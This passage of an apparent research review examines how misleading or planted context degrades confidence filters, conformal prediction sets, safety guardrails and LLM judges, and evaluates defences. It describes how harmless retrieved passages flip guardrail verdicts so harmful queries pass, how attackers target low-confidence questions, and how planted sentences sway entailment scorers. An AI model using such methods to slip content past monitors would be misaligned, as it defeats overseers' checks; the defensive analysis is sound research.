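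Gemma maintained the guaranteed 90% coverage either way, so the failure is not universal. But its coverage on questions just above its threshold fell from 86.6% to 70.6%, a loss offset by gains on other questions. Mistral's coverage is less certain because Hu and Su report 74% in one place and 81.2% in their detailed table. The table appears to come from the version in which one speaker has a title, though that cue made little difference elsewhere.

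A model's confidence before it reads any messages is a poor predictor of how it will respond to them. Qwen and Gemma originally gave the correct option almost the same average probability, 0.77 and 0.75. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, averaged 0.88, yet its coverage under its own threshold fell to 63.0%. Hu and Su tested it in only one run, but the result does not support the idea that larger or more confident models are less affected by wrong messages. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones might behave differently.

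The flips also limit what a new threshold can do. A looser threshold can restore coverage, but once a model scores a wrong option above the correct answer, any threshold that admits the correct answer to the set also admits the wrong one.

### Why fuller sets look more robust

The loss shrank from 16.1 points at a 90% target to 8.6 points at 95%. At 99% it vanished, and coverage stayed near 100% regardless of the messages' content. But stricter targets also produce larger sets, and a set that contains every option always includes the correct one, so the smaller loss is not necessarily a reason to choose a stricter target.

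With wrong messages in the context, the pooled system's sets held an average of 2.44 of the four options at a 90% coverage target and 3.31 at 95%. Randomly chosen sets averaging 3.31 options would include the correct one 83% of the time, so high coverage from such large sets is weak evidence that the model can identify the correct answer.

Coverage also depends on whether each model has its own threshold. When Hu and Su calibrated the models separately at a 95% target, coverage with wrong messages was about 90% for Qwen and about 88% for Mistral. Much of the loss at that target therefore came from applying one threshold to four different models. At a 90% target, three of the four models still fell well short with their own thresholds.

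Adaptive prediction sets (APS), another rule for building the sets, gives a similar false impression of safety. The rule described so far, LAC, includes or excludes each option based on its own probability, whereas APS adds options from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a calibrated limit. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites a proof that LAC can give the smallest sets on average. Nguyen and colleagues, who average the set sizes from both rules in their benchmark, note that APS typically gives larger sets.

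In Hu and Su's data, APS needed a limit of 0.9997. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. The three most probable options add up to 0.997, which is below the limit, so the set includes all four. If misleading messages then raise a wrong option to 0.97 and lower the correct one to 0.003, the set still includes all four, and coverage is unaffected even though the model has switched to a wrong answer.

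The APS sets contained an average of 4.0 of the four options. On the questions just above the threshold, their coverage changed by between −3 and +6 points, while the pooled system's coverage under LAC dropped by 40 points. Coverage alone would make APS look far more robust, but sets that include every option don't narrow down the answer. Comparisons of coverage between rules or targets should therefore also report average set size.

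### Why the two studies' figures cannot be combined

Both studies calibrated a filter on undisturbed examples, added false material and found that the filter missed its target. The resemblance ends there.

| | Chen and colleagues | Hu and Su |
|---|---|---|
| Material added | Plausible false claims | Six messages that each name an option |
| Where it went | Into the finished output, in place of true claims | Into the model's context, after the question |
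| What the target promises | No false claims in the output | The correct option is in the set |
| Failure counted | A false claim passes | The correct option drops out |
| Empty way to meet the target | Return nothing | Return every option |
| Cost of a stricter target | Lost true claims | More wrong options in the set |

The two failure rates measure different events. Chen and colleagues count a biography with one wrong date among 20 true claims as a complete failure, while Hu and Su count a set with the correct option and three wrong ones as a success. A 10-point drop in one rate has no fixed equivalent in the other, so their average would not describe any filter.

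The amount of added material is not comparable either, because no distractor rate corresponds to six unanimous messages. Chen and colleagues vary the distractor rate from 0% to 50%, and factuality depends partly on how many false claims there are to catch. Hu and Su always use six messages and leave the effect of fewer wrong speakers to future work.

The studies also support different conclusions about context. Only Hu and Su show that added text changes the scores of answers to the same question, using token probabilities in multiple-choice tests. They mention a similar loss with verbal confidence but do not report those runs because the runs cannot be reproduced from the released data. In Chen and colleagues' distractor test, the scorer's context stays accurate, so the test shows only how a filter handles false claims already in the output.

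Neither study used a retrieved passage as the disturbance. To measure the full effect in a retrieval system, a study would need to put a counterfactual passage into the context, let the model write freely, and give the scorer the same passage. The number of false claims that passed the filter and true claims that it deleted would then reflect the passage's effects on both writing and scoring.

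## Do models that screen or grade outputs change their verdicts when documents are added?

She et al. tested how retrieved Wikipedia passages affect filters that screen for safety rather than correctness. Adding harmless passages reversed about one verdict in ten, and most of the reversed verdicts had been correct. In other experiments, some models responded too little to relevant text, either because they relied on what they had learned in training or because they favored an incomplete record over the documents provided.

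### How a score becomes a verdict

An input guardrail labels the user's query as safe or unsafe before the main model answers it, and an output guardrail does the same for the response before the user sees it. A model judge grades an answer for correctness or quality. Guardrails and judges are usually language models that write their verdict as text, but there is still a score behind the label. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate it from the logits $z$ of the two possible labels:

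$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

A guardrail that always picks the more probable of two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", outputs "unsafe" when that label's probability is above 0.5. Suppose the logit for "unsafe" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "safe", so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.60. A passage that lowers this difference by 0.5 reduces the probability to 0.48 and flips the verdict. If the difference had been 4, the same reduction would only have lowered the probability from 0.98 to 0.97. We therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether a flip came from a small change in a doubtful case or a large change in a clear one.

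### Harmless passages and reversed safety verdicts

She and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail models, and two general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guardrails. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and added to each one the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest. Eight language models then wrote 54,179 responses to the expanded queries. Since the passages were harmless, adding them did not change the right verdict on any query or response.

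| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips that reversed a correct verdict | 72% | 64% of 150 labelled by hand |

In the input checks, every reversal of a correct verdict let a harmful query through. The share of harmful queries that the guardrails called safe rose by 7.3 points on average. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts. About nine in ten of those changes were from unsafe to safe, so the share of harmful queries it missed rose by roughly 19 points. Yet it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards in output checks, so an operator cannot infer a guardrail's robustness in one kind of check from its robustness in the other.

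The 64% figure for output checks is less precise because it rests on 30 flips per guardrail. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. She and colleagues take the 64% figure as evidence that guardrails missed harmful content they had previously caught, but some of the errors were false alarms. They labelled 200 flips, including 50 on responses to safe queries. Of the 200 flips, 127 reversed a correct verdict, but only 107 went from unsafe to safe, so at least 20 of the 127 must have changed a correct "safe" to "unsafe".

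The passages had a different effect on 1,569 safe queries from benchmarks that test for excessive caution. Input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of these flips were from "safe" to "unsafe", and false alarms fell overall. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. An operator could offset a shift towards "safe" by blocking queries at a lower probability of being unsafe, but this would repair only part of the damage, because 28% of the input flips on harmful queries also went from "safe" to "unsafe".

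A single passage caused most of the flips. In output checks, gpt-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to a peak of 15.5% with eight, while the other guardrails' rates rose by no more than 1.5 points. In input checks, flip rate understates the effect of further passages because it counts harmful and helpful flips alike. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips that let a harmful query through rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. With one passage, helpful flips nearly offset the harmful ones.

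The changed query format may have caused some of the flips that appeared when the first passage was added. The expanded query also included an instruction to answer using only the model's own knowledge and the documents, and She et al. did not test that instruction without passages.

In output checks, random passages produced flip rates 1.4 to 2.6 points lower than relevant passages did for four of the five guardrails. In input checks, random passages produced lower flip rates than relevant ones for three guardrails and higher rates for two. Replacing the keyword search with Contriever reduced most flip rates, but many verdicts still flipped.

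### More reasoning and a warning to ignore the passages

She and colleagues tried two general remedies. They first had the gpt-oss models reason longer before giving a verdict. The 20B model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they report results only for the 120B model. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points in input checks and 1.5 points in output checks. A smaller share of its input flips were harmful, but it still missed more harmful queries with the passages than without them. The extra reasoning also takes time and computation, which matters for a check that runs on every message.

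The other remedy was a prompt telling the guardrail that the message might contain retrieved documents and that it should ignore them. This lowered the flip rate slightly for all five output guardrails, and also lowered it for three of the five input guardrails. But it raised the share of flips that made the verdict worse for four of the five input guardrails.

### What other studies say about the scores

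She and colleagues recorded labels but not confidence scores, so their results do not show whether the flipped verdicts were doubtful to begin with. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did record scores, but they reworded the response instead of adding documents. They tested six guardrails and counted how often at least one rewording moved a response's score across the 0.5 boundary. Fewer than 1% of responses with an original safety score of 0.75 or above flipped, compared with 36% to 75% of those at 0.25 or below. Flips were therefore not confined to scores near the boundary, though the low-scoring group may have been small, since several of its rates are round figures such as 50% and 75%.

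Liu, Huang and colleagues found that guardrails are often too confident even without added documents. Across nine models, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for queries and 11.4% for responses. In a small test that comes closer to changing the context, they replaced the response with a blank space and had three versions of Llama Guard judge it after 100 safe queries and 100 unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average probability of 63% of being safe after a safe query but only 16% after an unsafe one. Changing only the query moved the average score across the boundary between safe and unsafe.

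Long stretches of harmless text can also make guardrails miss unsafe content. In *LongGuard* (2026), guardrails caught 76% of unsafe samples in inputs of about 250 tokens, but only 25% when harmless filler extended the inputs to 32,000 tokens. When the unsafe text was repeated to reach the same length, the catch rate fell by only about 18 percentage points. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe text rather than from length itself. The study again measured verdicts, but its result is consistent with harmless passages tending to push guardrails towards "safe".

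Recent work on guardrail calibration mostly compares performance across datasets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guardrails it tested, made many more errors at over 90% confidence than the paper's own model. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is right, and the best of them had an ECE of 0.206 on unfamiliar datasets. Neither result shows how a retrieved passage affects confidence scores, so it is unclear how many of the changed verdicts in She and colleagues' experiment an operator could have caught by sending low-confidence verdicts to a person.

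### Judges that change too little

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, argue that LLM judges respond too little to context. They tested 13 models as safety judges, including Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20B, on requests that used regional terms or recent slang. The judges saw each request alone, with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term, and with an explanation taken from another request. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time.

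This does not contradict the results of She and colleagues. Judges that kept just over 70% of their verdicts changed nearly 30%, which is more than the 10.9% that She and colleagues treated as a sign of brittleness. The studies differ in whether the judge had good reason to change its verdict. An explanation of a slang term may be a very good reason, but a Wikipedia passage on the topic of a harmful query is not.

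A judge may also keep its verdict because it already understood the slang, not because it is rigid. On 194 requests built around terms and events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests caught with the share of alarms that were right. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, perhaps because the models already knew the terms. Mismatched explanations barely changed F1, but the judges may still have changed verdicts, because corrections and new errors can cancel out in that score.

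Alloula and colleagues found better evidence of rigidity in a test where the correct verdicts did change. They rewrote the safety definition in the prompt, for example to make any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt kept the same rules but asked them to sort requests into "Category 1" and "Category 2", without mentioning safety. They could evidently apply much of the new definition, but tended to use the idea of safety they had learned in training when the prompt used that word.

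A guardrail or judge can therefore give added text too much or too little weight. It should use text that explains the item under review or sets the rules, and ignore text that only accompanies the item. Choosing a more responsive model may not help, because the judges that changed their verdicts most often after a useful explanation also tended to do so after a mismatched one. Nvidia's Nemotron safety guard changed its verdicts most often in all four experiments that Alloula and colleagues compared.

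### Judges with an incomplete record

The added text can also be a record that is mostly right. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. They used 48 cases in which the publisher of internet standards listed one standard as replaced by another. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, minus any sentence that stated the replacement. In most conditions it also saw one line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, no better than looking them up in the record.

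Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". They also included matched controls to detect judges that object to any old document. One control used the same citation in an answer about a date before the replacement, when the citation was still correct. Another, the decoy, cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. In an earlier pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also objected to 43 of 48 that were correct on the date in question, so its high catch rate was not evidence that it could tell the two apart.

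Each cell below gives the number of outdated citations caught, out of the 24 missing from the record, followed by the number of false alarms on the 48 decoys.

| What the judge saw besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| "In force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
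| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

All four judges caught fewer outdated citations with the damaged record than with the texts alone, and each drop was statistically significant. They missed most of the outdated citations they had caught without it, even though the statement "no replacement recorded" was true. Trusting the record was not unreasonable, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps, and it did prevent false alarms on the decoys.

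With the warning, three judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms also returned. The recovery was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and Gemma recovered little. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed the record against the texts in each case would have had little reason to flag more decoys. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

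The test is small and covers one collection of documents. A second random choice of missing replacements gave the same pattern, but the two choices overlapped and together covered only 36 cases. New standards often repeat the title and abstract of the ones they replace, which makes replacements easier to spot than in many contracts or regulations.

The judges passed most of the missed citations without comment. In a follow-up, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, so it could detect many of the conflicts it had previously passed without comment. GPT-5.5 reported a conflict twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

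## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An operator can respond to misleading context by moving the confidence threshold, improving the confidence score, or changing how the model reads its documents. Moving the threshold can restore the target error rate, but the filter then withholds much more of the useful output. Improved scores can better separate right answers from wrong ones, especially when some documents are irrelevant. But several of these scores check answers against the documents, so a planted passage can make a wrong answer look better supported than the right one.

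### Calibrating on disturbed examples

The most direct defence is to calibrate the filter on examples with the same disturbance it will face in use. Chen and colleagues tested this on outputs in which distractor claims had replaced 25% of the true claims. With a calibration rate of only 10%, the share of filtered biographies without a false claim stayed far below the target. With calibration rates of 25% and 50%, it rose to about the target.

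The guess matters, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each output has 20 claims, only distractor claims are false, and the threshold blocks each distractor claim independently with probability $q$. If each calibration output contains $m$ distractor claims, a 90% target sets the threshold so that $q^m = 0.9$. The probability that a test output with five distractor claims is error-free after filtering is then $q^5 = 0.9^{5/m}$.

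| Distractor rate in calibration | Distractor claims per output | Share that the threshold blocks | Test outputs without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 94.9% | 77% |
| 25% | 5 | 97.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 10 | 99.0% | 95% |

A threshold high enough to remove 98% of the distractor claims also removes every true claim that scores below it. Filtering left far more of Chen and colleagues' outputs empty when both sets contained 25% distractor claims than when neither set contained any. Empty outputs count as factual, so they account for part of the restored factuality. Some would have been empty even without a stricter threshold, because replacing claims with distractors leaves fewer true claims to keep. If each true claim has a 10% chance of passing, the chance of an empty output rises from 12% with 20 true claims to 21% with 15.

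Hu and Su recalibrated their pooled system, which averages four models' probabilities, on questions answered after the models had read unanimously wrong messages. Coverage returned to 90.0% overall and rose from 47.4% to 83.9% among questions just above the old threshold. The minimum probability for keeping an option in the set fell from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

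A system that acts only when a single option remains will act less often when sets are larger. The next table compares recalibration with the cruder remedy of keeping the undisturbed calibration data and raising the target to 95%. Every row describes the pooled system after wrong messages. The last column covers only questions on which the messages changed the system's top answer from right to wrong.

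| Calibration | Average set size | Questions on which the system acts alone | Changed answers on which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, 90% target | 2.4 | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Undisturbed, 95% target | 3.3 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Disturbed, 90% target | 3.1 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Both remedies prevent most of the wrong actions by referring nearly every question to a person. Raising the target is easier because it needs no disturbed examples, but coverage among questions just above the new threshold still fell 21 points short of 95%. Hu and Su compare the 3.6% of questions on which the system acted alone after recalibration with the 44.6% before it read any messages. That comparison overstates the effect of recalibration, because the messages had already reduced the share to 9.2% under the old threshold.

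Hu and Su also argue that recalibration is rarely practical, because the operator would have to know which questions the attacker will choose, and could then simply discard the messages. But an operator could apply the looser limit to every question that comes with messages, though this would mean more referrals on undisturbed questions. Hu and Su suggest calibrating on a mixture that includes synthetic conversations, but they did not test this.

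Calibrating on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed questions can underestimate the loss even when the operator guesses the attack rate correctly, because an attacker can choose which questions to target. When wrong messages were added to a random tenth of the questions, coverage fell by 14.3 points on those questions and about 1.4 points overall. When an attacker first sent harmless queries and then targeted the tenth on which the system reported least confidence, coverage fell by 40.2 points on that group and about 4 points overall. An operator who disturbed calibration questions at random, even at the correct rate, would have prepared for about a third of that loss.

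### Reweighting and separate thresholds

Reweighting is a standard repair for a change in the mix of questions. Each calibration question $x$ receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

If medical questions make up 10% of the calibration set and 30% of the questions in use, each medical question gets a weight of 3 and every other question a weight of about 0.78. When only the text surrounding the questions changes, every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. Hu and Su gave the method the best possible information by specifying in advance which questions would come with wrong messages, but its coverage was identical to that of ordinary calibration.

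Weights only change how much each recorded score counts, so counting the added text as part of the input does not help by itself. If the models answered every calibration question without added text, there are no recorded scores for questions with added text, so there is nothing to give extra weight to. Reweighting could work for a document store where 5% of the calibration questions already came with a counterfactual passage and the operator knows that this share has doubled, but not against an attacker who keeps changing the text.

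Setting a separate threshold for each model corrects for differences between models that exist before anyone adds text. Hu and Su's thresholds ranged from 0.000025 for Mistral to 0.0126 for Llama. These thresholds restore the target coverage when each model answers alone. But they are still based on scores from before text was added, so coverage for three of the four models fell well short of the 90% target under wrong messages. Qwen did better with its own threshold than with the shared one because its own was looser and admitted more options.

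### Methods built for small changes

Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for an attacker who alters the input slightly, for example by changing each pixel of an image by a tiny amount. If no permitted alteration can change a score by more than $\delta$, the operator can add that amount to the limit:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : p(y) \ge 1 - \hat\tau - \delta \,\}.$$

The set then still includes the correct option after any permitted alteration, if it included it before. The size of the downside depends entirely on $\delta$, and there is no obvious small value of $\delta$ for inserted text, because a passage may add hundreds of words even though it leaves the question's wording intact.

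The pooled system kept options with a probability of at least 0.103. Wrong messages lowered the probability of the correct option by an average of 0.15 even for Gemma, the most stable of the four models. Setting $\delta$ to 0.15 would push the pooled limit below zero, so the system would keep every option on every question. A robust method for text therefore needs a system that bounds how much a single passage can change the score.

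### Choosing a more stable model

An operator who can choose among models can measure their stability beforehand. Hu and Su recommend showing each candidate unanimously wrong messages and counting how often its answer flips. In two sets of runs with six models each, the rank correlations between flip rate and coverage under pressure were −0.89 and −0.71, where −1 would mean that models with lower flip rates always had higher coverage. Confidence and accuracy without messages predicted coverage under pressure poorly.

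The ranking transferred only moderately between kinds of task. Hu and Su used the flip rate on one task to predict coverage on another, and the median correlation over 42 pairs of tasks was −0.49, with six models per pair. This is a reason to run the test on questions similar to those the system will receive. A model that is stable on average can also be weak on some questions, as Gemma was on those just above its threshold.

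### Correcting a score for the support in the context

Soudani and colleagues leave the threshold alone and correct the uncertainty score. Their starting point is five conditions, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when documents enter the context. The correction then multiplies the original uncertainty $U$ by a factor:

$$U' = \bigl(k_4 - (k_1 E + k_2 R_1 + k_3 R_2)\bigr)\,U.$$

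Here $E$ measures how closely the model's answers with and without context agree, $R_1$ measures how well the context supports the answer given without it, and $R_2$ measures how well the context supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. In the most successful version, a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck computes $R_1$ and $R_2$. A search for weights that satisfied the axioms and raised AUROC on 300 validation questions per dataset gave $k_1 = k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$.

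The table gives the axioms in words, with the factor that results when each measure is exactly 0 or 1.

| Answer after adding documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Support it | Fall | 0.20 |
| Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise | 1.15 |
| Changes | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Fall | 0.30 |
| Changes | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise | 1.15 |
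| Stays the same | Have no bearing on it | Stay about level | 1.15 |

The factor is always close to $1.2 - 0.9R_2$ because it depends mostly on support for the new answer and hardly at all on whether the answer changed. Contradictory and irrelevant documents produce the same factor because neither gives any support.

For Llama 2 with documents from Contriever, the correction raised AUROC for all four scores that Soudani and colleagues tested it on. Eccentricity, the last score in the table, measures how widely the sampled answers scatter around their centre when mapped by similarity.

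| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.649 → 0.699 | 0.682 → 0.719 | 0.616 → 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 0.639 → 0.736 | 0.700 → 0.783 | 0.624 → 0.722 |
| Eccentricity | 0.636 → 0.718 | 0.682 → 0.749 | 0.621 → 0.714 |

These are improvements in ranking, which changing the threshold could not have produced. Most of the gain probably comes from lowering the uncertainty of supported answers. For semantic entropy on Natural Questions, the share of cases that met the first axiom rose from 77% to 88%, while the share that met the second, about contradicted answers, fell from 34% to 33%. The factor can raise uncertainty by at most 20%, which is too little to reverse the drop that retrieval can cause. When Contriever's documents turned right answers wrong on PopQA, the average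 degree-based uncertainty fell from 0.320 to 0.115, and a 20% increase would raise it only to 0.138.

The correction should help more against irrelevant documents. Mistral's degree-based uncertainty on PopQA was 0.05 with a random document and 0.03 with a gold passage, values that are hard to tell apart. If the random document supports nothing and the gold passage fully supports a changed answer, the correction changes these values to 0.06 and 0.009. It requires a moderate amount of extra computation, for one more answer without documents and a few calls to a small checking model.

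A planted passage turns the same arithmetic against the operator. Suppose it leads the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so that $E = 0$, $R_1 = 0.1$ and $R_2 = 0.9$. The factor is then

$$1.20 - (0.05 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.90 \times 0.9) = 0.385.$$

A wrong answer with an original uncertainty of 2.0 ends up at 0.77. If the model instead keeps its right answer despite the passage, then $E = 1$, both support values are 0.1, and the factor is 1.055. A right answer with an original uncertainty of 1.0 then ends up at 1.055, higher than the wrong answer, although it started with half the uncertainty. A filter with a limit of 1.0 would pass the wrong answer and withhold the right one, and no other limit would separate them correctly.

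Soudani and colleagues state the assumption behind this behaviour, that the context is factually correct and does not contradict itself. If so, an answer that moves closer to the documents also moves closer to the truth. The numbers above would be equally appropriate if the passage had corrected a mistake.

### Small entailment models

Entailment scorers for claim filters depend on the documents in the same way. They matched or beat language-model scorers in Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, but the researchers assumed that all the references in those tests were sound.

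Chen and colleagues' document-level scorer uses much less compute than a language model, but for a single rating the saving is smaller than they claim. They say the scorer needs less than a hundredth of the compute of gpt-oss-20B. By their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20B uses about 29 times as much compute as the scorer, and Qwen3 8B about 67 times as much. Averaging five separate ratings from the language model, as some of their tests do, would raise the figure for gpt-oss-20B to about 147 times.

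That averaging consistently improved language-model scorers, and asking them for a number worked better than asking for true or false. Step-by-step reasoning, highlighting the evidence and using a larger model gave no reliable gain. Within the Qwen3 family, scaling up made the scores worse.

The effect of a planted passage on an entailment scorer depends on how the scorer combines sentence scores. In the climate-agreement example, the true claim is that the president was a Democrat, and the false claim is that he was a Republican. The averages below count support as 1 and contradiction as 0, and assume that the model judges each sentence correctly.

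| Sentences in the reference | True claim, conservative rule | False claim, conservative rule | True claim, average | False claim, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gold | Supported | Contradicted | 1 | 0 |
| One gold, one counterfactual | Contradicted | Contradicted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One gold, two counterfactual | Contradicted | Contradicted | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One counterfactual | Contradicted | Supported | 0 | 1 |

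The averaging rule works like a vote, so an attacker can decide the result by adding sentences. The conservative rule protects against errors when sources conflict, but it lets anyone who can add a sentence suppress a fact. If the retriever returns only the counterfactual passage, both rules give the false claim the maximum score and accept it.

### Reading the model's internal state

A score that doesn't use the documents might avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer) to predict whether an answer is right. The probe is a logistic regression trained on answers already marked right or wrong. They tried giving it the hidden state of the last token, of the exact answer, or of the most or least uncertain token, as well as averages over several tokens.

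The last-token probe had a mean AUROC of 0.77 across three models and three question sets, compared with 0.68 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Zhou and colleagues favour the probe that averages several tokens, but its mean was also 0.77, even though they tried several ways of selecting the tokens and reported the best. On TruthfulQA, however, a score computed from Gemma's logits reached 0.79, higher than the best probe's 0.73.

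None of these comparisons included misleading context, so they do not show that a probe resists it. The probe uses hidden states from a model that has processed the misleading passage, so it might learn to detect agreement with that passage instead of correctness. Training the probe on questions without documents and testing it on counterfactual passages would show whether it resists misleading context. A probe adds very little computation per answer, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not offer.

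### Training a model to judge its passages

Liu and colleagues change the model itself with a method called NOVA, which follows three rules. When counterfactual passages are present, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without documents. Irrelevant passages should make no difference. When no passage helps, the model should again rely on what it learned in training.

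To build the training data, Liu and colleagues mixed gold, counterfactual, related and irrelevant passages for HotpotQA questions and had each model write 16 responses to every input. Each response had to judge each passage, judge the group as a whole, apply the rules and then state an answer with a confidence figure. Because they knew each passage's type, they could discard responses with wrong judgements, which removed more than half of Llama 3.1's usable responses. For each question, they then kept the remaining response whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right or to 0% if it was wrong. Balancing the kinds of context left 1,945 examples for fine-tuning.

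The table averages the results over four small open models and four question sets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Average confidence over three answers | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence figures alone | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Stating the rules in the prompt reduced the models' overconfidence but slightly worsened the ranking of their answers by confidence, so an operator could have got much the same benefit by moving the threshold. NOVA reduced overconfidence and improved the ranking. The fine-tuning without passage judgements brought almost no gain, which suggests that learning to assess the passages matters more than training on well-chosen confidence figures.

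Calibration also improved outside the training conditions. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.20 on two other question sets with five passages instead of three, and from 0.49 to 0.30 with documents that Contriever retrieved from Wikipedia. The improvements of 10.9% and 8.0% in the paper's abstract are differences in percentage points. In the main test, however, ECE stayed above 0.25 for all four models, a level that Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory.

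The evidence is weaker for conflicts between passages. Liu and colleagues also replaced the ordinary responses with NOVA's only on questions with conflicting evidence. ECE fell for both models they tested this way, but AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 and barely changed for Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 also lost about 5% in accuracy with NOVA, while the other three models gained 1 to 2 points. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. NOVA requires the ability to fine-tune the model. Once trained, the model needs to generate only one response per question, though a longer one.

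### Reading each passage separately

REPLUG, one of the systems in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, runs the model separately on each retrieved document and averages the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to documents that the retriever ranks higher. A planted passage can then affect its own run but not how the model processes the other documents.

With equal weights, this arrangement limits the damage an attacker can do. Suppose the system reads five passages, and in each run the model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 and the leading wrong one 0.1. An attacker replaces one passage and changes these probabilities to 0 and 1 in that run. The averages become 0.64 for the right option and 0.28 for the wrong one. In general, replacing one of $k$ passages can move any average by at most $1/k$, so the top answer is certain to stay on top if its original lead is greater than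 $2/k$. Here the original lead is 0.7, which exceeds 0.4, so the answer is safe from one replacement. It is not guaranteed to survive two, because they could erase a lead of up to 0.8.

This bound supplies the $\delta$ that robust conformal prediction lacks for ordinary prompts. With ten passages and one replacement, $\delta$ is 0.1. The prediction sets would still grow, but they would not automatically include every option. The retriever's weights weaken the guarantee, because a passage with a weight of 0.5 can move the average by 0.5. Attackers can seek a high weight by writing passages that closely match the question.

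The guarantee also protects whatever answer most runs give, whether or not it is true. If one gold passage and one counterfactual passage are retrieved with eight irrelevant ones, the two opposing runs may cancel out, so that the result depends on the model's guesses in the other eight. Accuracy also falls on questions that require facts from two documents, since no run includes both. Ten passages require ten runs of the model, although each has a shorter input.

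### What should happen when the context contradicts an answer?

Soudani et al. and Liu et al. agree that irrelevant text should leave a model's confidence roughly unchanged, but they disagree about contradiction. Under Soudani et al.'s second axiom, confidence should fall if the model keeps its answer when the documents contradict it. The first rule of NOVA, from Liu et al., is that confidence should return to its level without documents when the model is given a counterfactual passage.

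Bayes' rule shows what separates the two positions. If "right" means that the model's original answer is correct, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{conflict})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{conflict})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{conflict} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{conflict} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right. A carefully edited reference work might contradict 2% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A contradiction then multiplies the odds by 2/60, which lowers them to 0.13 and the probability that the answer is right to 12%. If an attacker instead plants contradictions on half of all questions, regardless of what the model would have answered, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be contradicted, so the probability stays at 80%.

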